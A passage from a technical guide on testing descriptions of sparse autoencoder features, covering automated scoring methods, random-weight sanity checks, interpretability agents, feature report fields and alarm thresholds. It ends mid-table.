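The tests in the earlier sections require a person to examine each feature, and a dictionary can contain millions of them. Most published descriptions therefore come with an automatic score, usually from a language model that tries to predict the feature's activations from the description. A high score is useful only if the mistakes we care about would lower it.

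A description can leave out a necessary condition, as "stop" does for the neuron that activates on "stop" only when a word like "don't" comes before it. It can include inputs that don't activate the feature, as "words that start with S" does for the latent that is inactive on "short". It can also leave out similar inputs that do activate the feature, as "Golden Gate Bridge" does for the latent that is weakly active on similar bridges.

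### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The GPT-2 neuron project introduced simulation, the oldest of these scores. A language model reads the description and some text, then predicts the feature's activation at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Paulo and colleagues note that testers usually mix the most strongly activating texts with random ones to save money, which biases the score.

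The "stop" neuron illustrates the bias if we treat its activation as yes or no. If the sample contains 20 occurrences of "stop" after a negation and 5 others, the description "stop" gets a correlation of about 0.89. In ordinary text, there might be 80 other occurrences for every 20 after a negation, and the correlation would be about 0.45. EleutherAI also warns that simulation favours broad descriptions. Simulation is also expensive, at an estimated $96,000 per million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, compared with $2,540 for the two simpler tests that follow.

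In detection, a language model judge reads the description and several short texts, then predicts which ones activate the feature. EleutherAI's version uses 50 activating texts, five from each decile, and 20 random inactive ones. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating texts that the judge accepts and the share of inactive texts that it rejects.

Detection can catch a description that fits only the strongest activations, because the activating texts come from every decile. If half of the texts that activate the Golden Gate Bridge latent are about other things, the judge should reject that half, lowering the score to about 0.75. But the inactive texts are random, so a description that is too broad can still get a nearly perfect score unless the tester adds close negatives.

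Fuzzing tests whether the description identifies the right tokens. The judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the activating tokens. EleutherAI used 70 activating texts, marking the activating tokens in 50 and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other 20. Fuzzing catches a description that names the right topic but the wrong word. A description that names the right word but leaves out the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to run both.

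EleutherAI also found that its judge recognised almost none of the wrongly marked texts as wrong. A judge that accepts every marking is right on 50 of 70 texts, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. A fuzzing score should therefore come with separate accuracies for correct and incorrect markings.

### Writing new inputs from the description

In generation scoring, a language model writes texts that fit the description, and the score is the share of them that activate the feature. EleutherAI calls this share precision because it treats the description as a prediction of the activation. In the table of counts, the share is A / (A + C), labelled sensitivity. A low share can reveal that the description omits a condition. Given the description "stop", the model might write "the bus will stop here", which does not activate the neuron.

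EleutherAI asked for ten texts based on each of 300 descriptions of GPT-2 latents, but a significant fraction of the descriptions failed to produce activating texts. EleutherAI couldn't tell whether those descriptions lacked necessary context or the writer had done a poor job. Tian and colleagues' method can help distinguish these cases because it generates texts from activating examples instead of the description. If those texts activate the latent and the texts written from the description don't, the description is probably the problem.

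Generation can't detect a description that is too narrow. If the description is "stop after don't", all ten texts may activate the neuron and give a perfect score, even though the neuron also activates on "can't stop". Generation can also miss a description that is too broad, because a writer given only "stop" could happen to write the conventional "don't stop" ten times.

| Score | Missing necessary condition | Overlooked inactive case | Overlooked confusable input that activates the feature |
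|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Rarely caught | Rarely caught | Caught only if the sample includes weak activations |
| Detection with random negatives | Rarely caught | Rarely caught | Caught if it is common among activating texts |
| Fuzzing | Caught only if a wrongly marked token fits the description | Rarely caught, because every text activates the feature | Caught if it is common among activating texts |
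| Generation | Caught if the writer varies the context | Caught if the writer happens to include it | Not caught, because every text fits the description |

Only the generation test checks for texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature, and ten texts are too few to find rare exceptions. So a description could score well on all four tests and still omit "short".

### Tests that need no description

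A low score can also mean that the feature is hard to describe. To measure this separately, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, ICLR 2026) removes the description from the test. A person or a language model sees five excerpts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The person or model tries to find the intruder, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The four activating excerpts come from the same decile of activation strength, so the test can measure weak and strong activations separately.

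The two researchers did the task themselves for 105 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so a language model seems to be a reasonable substitute for human judges. But the researchers saw only 10 to 20 sets of excerpts for most latents, and 16 correct out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 56% to 94%.

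In another version, all five excerpts activate the latent, but one comes from a different activation decile. If a latent meant the same thing at every strength, a model could only guess which excerpt this was. Llama 3.1 70b found a very weak activation among four very strong ones 51% of the time, but it found a strong one among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. This may be because the weak examples have less in common with one another, so one of them looks more out of place than the strong example does.

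The intruder test can't reveal errors in a description, but it helps to explain a low detection score. If people find the intruder easily but the description scores badly, the description needs revising. If both scores are low, the feature may have no pattern that a reader can recognise. But high intruder accuracy doesn't show what the pattern is. Four pictures of dogs on carpets would make a bear in a forest easy to spot, whether the feature responds to dogs, pets or carpets.

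Paulo and Belrose also compared human accuracy on the intruder test with the other scores. The correlation was 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection, perhaps because fuzzing and the intruder test both highlight tokens and detection doesn't. An alternative that takes less compute uses a small embedding model to measure whether activating excerpts resemble one another more than they resemble inactive ones. Its correlation with human accuracy was 0.42 before the researchers trained the embedding model for the task and 0.78 afterward.

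CE-Bench, the set of paired stories mentioned earlier, also needs no description. It runs both stories in a pair through the model and the SAE, then scores how strongly the latents' activations differ. Because it doesn't use a language model as a judge, the scoring takes little compute and avoids errors by a judge. But the stories differ in so many ways that a good score can't support any particular description.

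### SAEs with random parts

If these scores measured whether an SAE had found the model's real features, they should be much lower for an SAE with random parts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training three handicapped versions of several kinds of SAE:

- The frozen decoder has random decoder columns that never change.
- The soft-frozen decoder has columns that can move during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
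- The frozen encoder has random encoder rows that never change, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

For each SAE, the evaluation used 200 latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 top activating texts, then used the description to sort 50 activating texts from 50 random inactive ones. The abstract reports interpretability scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The detailed results report 0.88 for the soft-frozen version of one SAE.

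The comparison sounds more damaging than it is, because the soft-frozen SAE is far from random. Its encoder, which determines when each latent is active, can learn freely. The decoder columns also have more freedom than a similarity of 0.8 suggests. If r is the random starting direction, a column can become

0.8 r + 0.6 v

where v is any direction at right angles to r. The column can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction that training favours. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random column has practically no chance of starting within 0.8 of a given true feature. That's right, but a latent may not need to get so close to be useful.

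The frozen encoder is a better control for descriptions of inputs, because random directions determine when its latents are active. It did much worse, but roughly 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7, so a fair number of random directions have descriptions that predict their activations reasonably well. This is probably because a model's activations are already organised by meaning, so the texts that lie furthest along any direction often have something in common.

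### The audit of SAE benchmarks

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. One of these tests has a language model describe 1,000 random latents and another one predict their activations from the descriptions. Chanin ran it five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation s of 0.004. If someone tests two SAEs once each, the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level is

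2.78 × s × √2 ≈ 0.016

where 2.78 is the usual multiplier when five runs provide the estimate of s. In Chanin's runs with 200 latents, the standard deviation was closer to 0.01. Korznikov and colleagues also used 200 latents and ran their interpretability test once per SAE, so their gap of 0.02 or 0.03 could be mostly noise.

Chanin also tested two damaged SAEs:

| SAE | Interpretability score |
|---|---|
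| Trained | 0.790 |
| Trained, with the decoder columns shuffled among the latents | 0.790 |
| Random weights, with about as many active latents per token | 0.694 |

Shuffling the decoder changes what every latent adds to the reconstruction, but it had no effect on the score because the test uses only the activations. The random SAE scored about 0.10 lower, a difference far larger than the noise. So the score distinguishes a trained encoder from a random one on average, but random weights can still reach 0.69.

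We don't know whether a higher interpretability score means that an SAE has found more of the model's true features. Chanin checked some of SAEBench's other tests on artificial data with known features, but the interpretability test can't be checked this way because it needs real language. Two of the tests Chanin checked, which both remove latents and measure the effect on a classifier, did badly. When they removed 500 latents, scores fell as the SAEs trained. Even at its standard setting, one of the two ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

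### What this implies for one feature

These studies compare averages over whole SAEs, so we can't use them to judge whether the description of a particular latent is right. If a random direction is active mainly on words about deadlines, "words about deadlines" is an accurate description of it. A high score doesn't show that the model uses the direction as a unit. Showing that requires the ablation tests from the previous section.

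The noise for a single feature is also much larger than 0.016. If a judge sorts 90 of 100 texts correctly, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 82% to 95%. To compare two descriptions of the same feature, it's better to run both on the same texts and look only at those where exactly one description gives the right answer. Suppose the descriptions score 90 and 87 out of 100, with the first alone right on five texts and the second alone right on two. If the descriptions were equally good, these seven texts would split at least this unevenly about 45% of the time.

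### An agent with a researcher's tools

All these scores evaluate a finished description. An agent (a language model that can use tools over many steps) can instead write an input, read the activation and revise the description. Parkhamchuk and Payne built one for SAE latents in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with tools similar to those on Neuronpedia. They first checked 50 descriptions from Delphi, EleutherAI's automated pipeline, and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven had problems with sensitivity, seven covered the latent's inputs when its outputs would have described it better, two were wrong and three were hard to read.

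The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could look up examples at different activation levels, inactive examples, and the output tokens that a latent promotes. It could also steer the model, score a description and save notes. Its most useful tool tested hypotheses on texts that should activate the latent, texts that shouldn't, pairs that differ in one element, and texts designed to disprove the current description. In one case, sentences about music videos showed that a latent responded to recorded evidence, not to the word "video" in general.

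An investigation cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, which is about 2,000 to 8,500 times what Paulo and colleagues paid for a description from a single prompt. On the 27 latents that all three methods described, it didn't produce better scores:

| Who wrote the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Similarity of embeddings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
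| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

(The post's summary gives the human score as 58%, but that's for detection alone.)

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human descriptions were better and scored lower because they were more detailed. For one latent, Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while the human description, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Their explanation is plausible, because a judge can misapply a description with several qualifications. But some of the human descriptions may also have been wrong. To find out, someone who didn't write the descriptions could apply them to the same test texts by hand. If that person did much better than Haiku, the problem would be Haiku's judging rather than the descriptions.

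The agent's own mistakes are easier to interpret. On one latent, it tested four theories and then rephrased its description 45 times, trying for a 2% improvement, without investigating further. In several runs it found the right description and then replaced it with a worse one. Steering was the tool designed for latents best described by their outputs, but the agent rarely used it because steering didn't improve its scores. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both the agent and Delphi.

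Choosing the description with the highest score can make it look more accurate than the others when it isn't. Suppose 45 descriptions are all 80% accurate, and each is scored on a different set of 100 texts. The best of the 45 will score about 89% on average. The effect is smaller when all the descriptions are scored on the same texts, but it doesn't disappear. Only a test on new texts can show whether the chosen description is better.

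### An agent that starts from a question

Someone has to choose the latent that the Gemma agent investigates. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe InterpAgent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. It starts instead from a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text" and works in two stages.

The first stage finds candidate features by running groups of prompts through the model, regrouping the prompts by their activations, and testing which features are more active in one group than in the others. It corrects for the number of tests and drops features with small effects. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them. The surviving features were significantly more active on prompts from their category than on random controls, for five language families, code, mathematics and harmful content. This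 is a fairly weak check, because the method selects features for this same difference and random controls are easy to tell apart from the category.

The second stage tests descriptions of one feature. For each description, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't. It then ranks the descriptions on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing, looks for weaknesses in the leading ones, and proposes revisions. If two descriptions with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic. For one feature, the initial description was about technology and troubleshooting, and the revisions added that the text is informal French. For another, the agent kept competing descriptions, including one about code and equations and one about terms from medical research.

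Marin-Llobet and Ferrando allowed up to four revisions per feature and counted how often one of them ranked above the initial description:

| Model writing the descriptions | A revision ranked first | Features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 83.3% | 60 |

They present this as a consistent improvement, but the comparison favours the revisions. If four revisions and one initial description are all equally good, a revision will rank first 80% of the time by chance. Two of the results are close to 80%, and GPT-4o mini's is well below it. The chance level is lower for features with fewer revisions, so some of the improvement could be real. Comparing the initial description with one final revision on new texts would show whether it is.

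The prompts also depend on the hypothesis under test. A narrow description leads to narrow prompts, which may all activate the feature, so the agent can miss that the feature is also active on many other kinds of text. The agent also uses few prompts. Even if all 12 positive prompts activate the feature, it could still be inactive on up to about 22% of such texts. The agent keeps a log of its prompts, measurements and revisions, so a reviewer can look for these problems.

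### A routine for checking one description

A reviewer can avoid most of these problems with five steps:

1. Before anyone writes a description, set aside test texts that the writer, whether a person or an agent, will never see. These might be 100 activating texts from across the deciles, 100 random inactive texts and 100 close negatives. Use them once, on the final description.
2. Use one language model to write the description and a different one to judge it. If the same model does both, it may understand its own vague wording in a way that other readers wouldn't. The judge should see only the description and the test texts.
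3. Report the judge's accuracy separately for each kind of text.
4. Check by hand the texts on which the judge and the feature disagree. The judge may have misapplied the description, the description may be wrong, or the SAE latent may have a gap.
5. Run the same procedure on random features and compare the scores.

If the reviewer checks only the disagreements in the fourth step, the score can rise but not fall. Suppose the judge is right on 180 of 200 texts, and the reviewer finds that it misapplied the description on 8 of the other 20. The corrected accuracy is 94%. But if the judge also misapplied the description on 9 of the 180 texts and got the right answer by luck, the true accuracy is 89.5%. The reviewer should therefore check a random sample of the agreements as well.

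For the random features, the reviewer can draw random encoder rows and set each threshold so that the feature is active about as often as the real one. A real feature that is no easier to describe than these would outscore all of 20 random ones about 5% of the time. The reviewer can also measure the judge's score without useful information by giving it a description of an unrelated feature, as EleutherAI did. If a real feature scores no better than the random ones, its description may still be accurate, but the score is not evidence that the trained feature differs from a random one.

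## Writing the report

The tests in the earlier sections produce edited inputs, counts, scores and a list of failures. A researcher who publishes only a label and a few strong examples doesn't show readers which other descriptions the tests ruled out. A feature report records the evidence in a fixed set of fields, so readers can easily see which tests were completed and which are missing.

There is no accepted standard for such a report. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) says that the field has no widely accepted and enforced way to audit its experiments. It describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also calls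 for established reporting practices. Since 2001, biologists have had a standard called MIAME, which lists the minimum that a paper on a microarray experiment must report. The form below combines what separate interpretability studies already report, and nobody has adopted it as a standard.

### The fields

| Field | What the tester writes | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model version, layer, dictionary, index, activation rule, threshold | Whether two people are studying the same feature |
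| Selection | How the tester found the feature, among how many candidates, on which data | How much of its apparent quality is luck |
| Claim | The conditions, and the corpus they apply to | What result would refute it |
| Necessary conditions | Each property, the edit that removed it, and the counts | Whether the feature depends on the property or on something that accompanies it |
| Inactive cases | Inputs that fit the claim but leave the feature inactive, with counts | How often the feature misses |
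| Confusable inputs | Look-alikes that activate the feature, and look-alikes that don't | Whether the description is too broad or too narrow |
| Neighbouring features | Similar features, and an input that separates each from this one | Whether the label fits this feature or a whole group |
| Effect on outputs | The intervention, its size, the controls and the result | Whether the feature affects what the model does |
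| Never tested | Inputs that the claim covers but the tester didn't try | How far the claim goes beyond the evidence |

The effect on outputs needs its own field because a feature can match a concept closely without affecting the output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested features that counted as recovered by SAEs based on correlation. Up to 77% of them had no causal effect in a degraded SAE, compared with 9% in an excellent one. Some of these inert features had a cosine similarity of about 1 with the feature they matched.

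This field should also state the assumptions behind any causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers and found none with a dedicated section on such assumptions. They propose that researchers list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. For an ablation, one assumption is that the replacement value doesn't disrupt the model in general. A simple test is to repeat the ablation with a different value.

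The tester should write "not measured" where no test was run and "none found" where a search found nothing. If the tester looked for a pattern in what the feature responds to and couldn't find one, they should report that too. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes records for individual latents, each with an identifier, its overlap with latents in another dictionary, and an interpretive note where the researchers could offer one. Two of the latents are marked "incoherent", which is more useful than a forced label because the next person knows that someone looked.

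Testers who report on many features may want a format that software can search. *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (2026) uses "claim cards" for findings from brain scans. Each card combines a readable statement with separate entries for the dataset, the sample size, the effect size and its standard error.

A completed form can still describe weak tests. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to set minimum requirements without being treated as proof of correctness.

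### The code-error feature

Templeton and colleagues published enough about their code-error latent to fill in part of the form. The entries below come from their written account, which includes the hand-made tests described earlier.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Claude 3 Sonnet, version 3.0, released March 4, 2024; residual stream, middle layer; dictionary of 1,048,576 latents; latent 1013764; ReLU. Threshold: not stated |
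| Selection | Found while looking for latents active on code. Number of candidates: not stated |
| Claim | Represents a broad variety of errors in code, not necessarily all of them |
| Necessary conditions | Being in code, suggested by inactivity on typos in English prose. Edits with counts: not reported |
| Inactive cases | Not measured |
| Confusable inputs | Inactive: typos in English prose. Active: some deliberate failures, such as a script containing "exit 1" |
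| Neighbouring features | Latents for other kinds of errors suspected, none named |
| Effect on outputs | Clamping it high produced a false error message; clamping it negative produced output as if the bug were absent, or corrected code. Setting it to zero: not reported |
| Never tested | No list |

The blank for inactive cases limits the claim most. The published evidence gives us some reason to expect an error in the code when the latent is active, but almost no information about whether the latent will be active when there is an error. Misses are more likely if, as suspected, other latents respond to other kinds of errors.

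Without a list of untested inputs, we also can't tell whether the researchers never tried an input or tried it and didn't report it. For example, correct code that handles errors would be an obvious test. One of the latent's top examples contains an exception handler, but it also contains a request to a web address that is meant to fail, so we can't tell which of the two activates the latent.

Other blank fields make the result hard to reproduce. Templeton and colleagues didn't publish the layer number or a threshold for counting the latent as active, and the model is proprietary. They wanted to show that interpretable features exist in a large model, which didn't require most of these fields, but someone who cites the latent as a bug detector needs them.

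### What a Neuronpedia page contains

Most people first see a feature on a public page. Neuronpedia has one for latent 57333 in a dictionary of about 262,000 latents for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. Its label is "arabic script and symbols". The page lists the dictionary, the labelling method, the labelling model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and the corpus, and it has a section for similar features. The corpus contains 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each from two collections of chat data. The latent is active on about 23,000 of the corpus's 122 million tokens (0.019%).

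This covers most of the identity field and part of the neighbours field. It leaves out the activation threshold, necessary conditions, inactive cases, look-alikes and untested inputs. The researcher also has to add how they chose this latent, because the site makes pages for whole dictionaries and can't record that.

The page also lists the output tokens that the latent most directly promotes and suppresses. None of the ten promoted tokens is in Arabic script, and one of the suppressed ones is an Arabic letter. This doesn't contradict the label, which describes inputs, and such lists are often hard to interpret for a middle layer. But the page gives no evidence that the latent makes the model write Arabic, which a reader might assume from the label "arabic script".

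The label is based on a small amount of text. For this labelling method, Neuronpedia gives the labelling model 24 tokens around each maximum activation and the top ten promoted tokens. For one latent, the model did not reach an answer, and the site published the model's working as the label. That working lists only ten top activating tokens, including "Lookout", "locked" and "DIAG". If the Arabic latent's label came from a similar number, the model was given about one in every 2,300 of the latent's active tokens.

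Different methods can produce different labels for the same latent. Neuronpedia has three for latent 5646 in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary:

- "phrases related to webpage elements and structures"
- "'page' or 'pages'"
- "page variations and constructs"

A mention of page 12 of a novel would help choose between a label about the word "page" and one about web pages, because it fits only the first. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes a latent that also received two labels. An older method labelled it "citation numbers". A newer method, which also lists the token after each top activation, labelled it "say 8" because that token was always "8". The newer label summarises the examples better, but only an intervention can show whether the latent makes the model say "8".

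Even the activation rule can be unclear. The page for latent 5646 lists the architecture as JumpReLU but the activation function as ReLU, and the two rules would make the latent active on different sets of tokens. A tester should check the dictionary's own files before copying either into the identity field.

Neuronpedia makes many of the missing fields easy to fill in. Visitors can enter a sentence and read the activations, add their own explanations, and vote on existing ones. A tester could start with a feature's page and add twenty close negatives in an afternoon.

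### How the feature was chosen

A feature picked from thousands can seem to track a concept by chance. Suppose a researcher wants a latent that separates paradoxes from ordinary statements and tests each latent on five texts of each kind. A latent that is active on a random half of all texts has a 1 in 1,024 chance of sorting all ten correctly. If all 16,384 latents in a dictionary behaved like this, about 16 would get a perfect score without having anything to do with paradox. The chance that any of those 16 would also sort ten new texts perfectly is about 1.6%.

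The data used to select a feature therefore can't also be used to test it. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select their candidates and another 1,755 to measure the effects of interventions. When Templeton and colleagues compared features with neurons in general, they drew 100 of each at random instead of using their hand-picked examples.

Knockoffs, the artificial copies of features mentioned earlier, are another way to account for selection. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* used them to look for latents related to sentiment in Pythia-70M:

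1. Run 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, through the model. Of the SAE's 32,768 latents, keep the 512 with the highest average activation.
2. Generate a knockoff for each of the 512 latents without using the sentiment labels.
3. Fit one logistic regression that predicts the label from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero.
4. For each latent j, compute W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|, where β_j is the latent's coefficient and β̃_j is its knockoff's.
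5. Find the smallest threshold t that satisfies the condition below, and select every latent with W_j ≥ t.

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

A latent unrelated to sentiment is as likely to score negative, meaning its knockoff did better, as positive. The number of latents with large negative scores therefore estimates how many unrelated latents have large positive ones. The target false discovery rate, q, was 0.1, which gave a threshold of 0.158. With 129 latents passing, the condition allows at most 11 latents with scores of −0.158 or below.

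The paper says researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. But the method limits only the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, so the share in a single run can be higher. The guarantee also requires knowing how the activations are distributed. The paper uses a normal distribution instead of the actual one, although SAE activations are never negative and many are zero on most inputs.

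The results also don't support the paper's claim that the other 383 latents carry no information about sentiment. The method controls false positives but not misses. If two latents carry the same information, the regression may give most of the weight to one of them. Keeping only the 512 most active latents at the start may also have excluded rarely active but informative ones.

The paper reports that the average score of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average size of the rejected scores, and treats this as evidence of a clear separation. Part of that gap comes from the selection itself, since picking the top quarter of normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the sentences used to fit the regression, so a fair estimate of how well the 129 latents predict sentiment would need new sentences.

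A selection field for one of these latents could read "one of 129 selected from 512 by knockoffs, target false discovery rate 0.1". The claim field would still be empty, because the method doesn't identify what activates the latent.

### An index belongs to one dictionary

The number 1013764 is a position in a list. Another SAE trained on the same layer will have a different latent at that position, and may have no matching latent anywhere. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how well latents reproduce when the amount of training data changes in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

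They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using encoder rows and once using decoder columns. A latent has a consistent counterpart if both pairings give it the same partner, and it counts as a strict match if both similarities are also above 0.7. The table includes ReLU SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents per batch of tokens instead of per token.

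| SAE | Training tokens | Consistent counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Even with 50 million tokens, most latents had no strict match in the reference SAE, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well and still divide them differently.

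A latent and its consistent counterpart in another SAE can have different descriptions. Latent 411 in the smallest ReLU SAE was described as medical words, particularly those about cancer and research. Its counterpart, latent 2629 in the reference SAE, was described as mathematical expressions, code and formatting. In a pair with high similarity, both descriptions were about comparative adjectives and adverbs.

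Two of the three example pairs have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. If they did, SAEs with different random starts may agree even less. The study didn't vary the random start. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which identically trained SAEs learned different features. However, Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that the features that change with the random start contribute little to reconstruction, and that groups of them span similar directions from one start to the next.

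Whether two latents match also depends on what we compare. Suvorikova and colleagues distinguish decoder directions, activations and effects on the output. They measure the similarity of two latents' activations h_j and h_k as

ρ = E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²] E[h_k²])

where E is the average over inputs. They prove that decoder columns can be identical while ρ is 0, and at right angles while ρ is 1. Suppose a latent in one dictionary splits into two in another, each active on half of its inputs at the same strengths. Each half then has ρ = √0.5, or about 0.71, with the original, even if all three decoder columns are the same.

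A report that mentions a match in another dictionary should give the similarity measure and its value. Before claiming that the model has a feature for Arabic script, rather than just that one SAE has such a latent, the tester should look for matches in SAEs trained from different random initializations. If they find none, the claim should name the SAE that contains the latent.

### Wording that matches the evidence

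*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) shows how to describe a feature when there is little evidence for it. Lee gave Gemma 3 4B 85 statements, including contradictions such as an object that is entirely red and not red, paradoxes such as "This sentence is false", and coherent controls. He then searched a dictionary of 16,384 latents for ones more active on one type of statement than on the others. Latent 753 was active on three of the 32 paradoxes (9%) and on none of the other 53 statements.

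Lee calls this latent and the others he selected "candidates, not semantic identifications", because he used the same 85 prompts to select them and to display their activations. Labelling this one a "paradox feature" would be premature. If a latent is active on three of the 85 prompts at random, all three will be paradoxes about 5% of the time, so among 20 such latents we would expect one to be active only on paradoxes. The prompts also came in families, with four versions of each paradox, so the latent may be responding to a single paradox in three wordings.

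Lee words another result in the same study more firmly. A linear classifier trained on the model's activations distinguished coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 at its best layer. He tested it on families that weren't in its training data and corrected for the number of layers he tried. He still doesn't call this a representation of impossibility, partly because every coherent statement was a control.

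Here is how the wording could change with the evidence:

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A difference on the data used for selection | "A candidate for paradox" | "Detects paradox" |
| The same difference on new texts | "More active on paradoxes than on controls in these texts" | "Represents paradox" |
| Paired edits that turn the feature off | "Inactive in 38 of 40 texts after we removed the self-reference" | "Requires self-reference" |
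| Selection by knockoffs | "Associated with sentiment, target false discovery rate 0.1" | "Genuinely encodes sentiment" |
| Clamping to a high value | "Can make the model report an error" | "The model uses it to find errors" |
| Ablation with matched controls | "The model relies on it for this task" | "Responsible for this ability" |

Templeton and colleagues mostly follow this pattern when describing the code-error latent. But when clamping the latent made the model correct a bug, they took this as evidence of "a deep connection" with the model's understanding of bugs. "Clamping it to a negative value made the model correct the bug in one prompt" would be closer to what they found.

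The claim field for latent 753 could read "active on three of 32 paradox prompts and none of 53 others, selected from 16,384 latents using the same prompts". Lee says the next steps are to run the candidates on a much larger independent corpus and read the top activating texts before writing any description. He also recommends minimal pairs and interventions to check whether unrelated behaviour also changes.

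## What users of the report can and cannot rely on

A feature report can be accurate and still lack the number that a reader needs. Precision helps someone who sees a latent activate, but not someone who sees it stay inactive. Each decision depends on different fields:

| User | Decision | Fields that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor builder | Whether to use the feature as an alarm, and at what threshold | Inactive cases, confusable inputs |
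| Someone steering a model | How far to raise or lower the feature | Effect on outputs |
| Circuit analyst | Whether the label applies at the activation they see | Claim, with precision at each activation level |
| Auditor | What to conclude when the feature is inactive | Inactive cases, never tested |
| Scientist using a biological model | Whether the feature follows the biology or a simpler cue | Necessary conditions, confusable inputs |

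### How many alarms are correct

Suppose an engineer wants an alarm for a pattern that occurs in 1 of 10,000 inputs. The feature has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that it is active on 0.1% of the inputs without the pattern. In a million inputs, 100 contain the pattern and the alarm catches 90 of them. The other 999,900 set off about 1,000 false alarms, so only 90 of 1,090 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. In general,

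share of alarms that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of inputs with the pattern, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate.

When the pattern is this rare, lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than raising the sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would make 9% of the alarms correct, while a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would make 47% correct. But establishing a rate that low would require testing about 30,000 inputs without the pattern and getting no false alarms. A report of no activations on 300 random texts only shows that the rate is probably below about 1%, and at a rate of 1%, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct.

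Few reports will contain 30,000 tests, and those tests might not resemble the engineer's data. The list of confusable inputs is often more useful, because the engineer can check how common each kind is in their data. If a code-error feature is also active on correct code that handles errors, it might work well on customer emails but badly on a software company's data.

A monitor can be useful even if only 8% of its alarms are correct, because it narrows a million inputs to 1,090 that need checking. Suppose a slower model that uses more compute checks those and confirms 95% of the correct alarms but only 1% of the false ones. About 86 correct alarms and 10 false ones remain, so about 90% are correct. Overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 86%. This assumes that the second model doesn't tend to make mistakes on the same inputs as the feature.

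### Choosing a threshold

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that using a code-error feature as an alarm involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed errors. An engineer can still use the feature this way, but has to choose a threshold according to how serious each kind of mistake is.

There are no published figures for the feature's sensitivity or false-alarm rate, so the ones below are invented. They assume 10,000 pieces of code, 100 of which contain an error.

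| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
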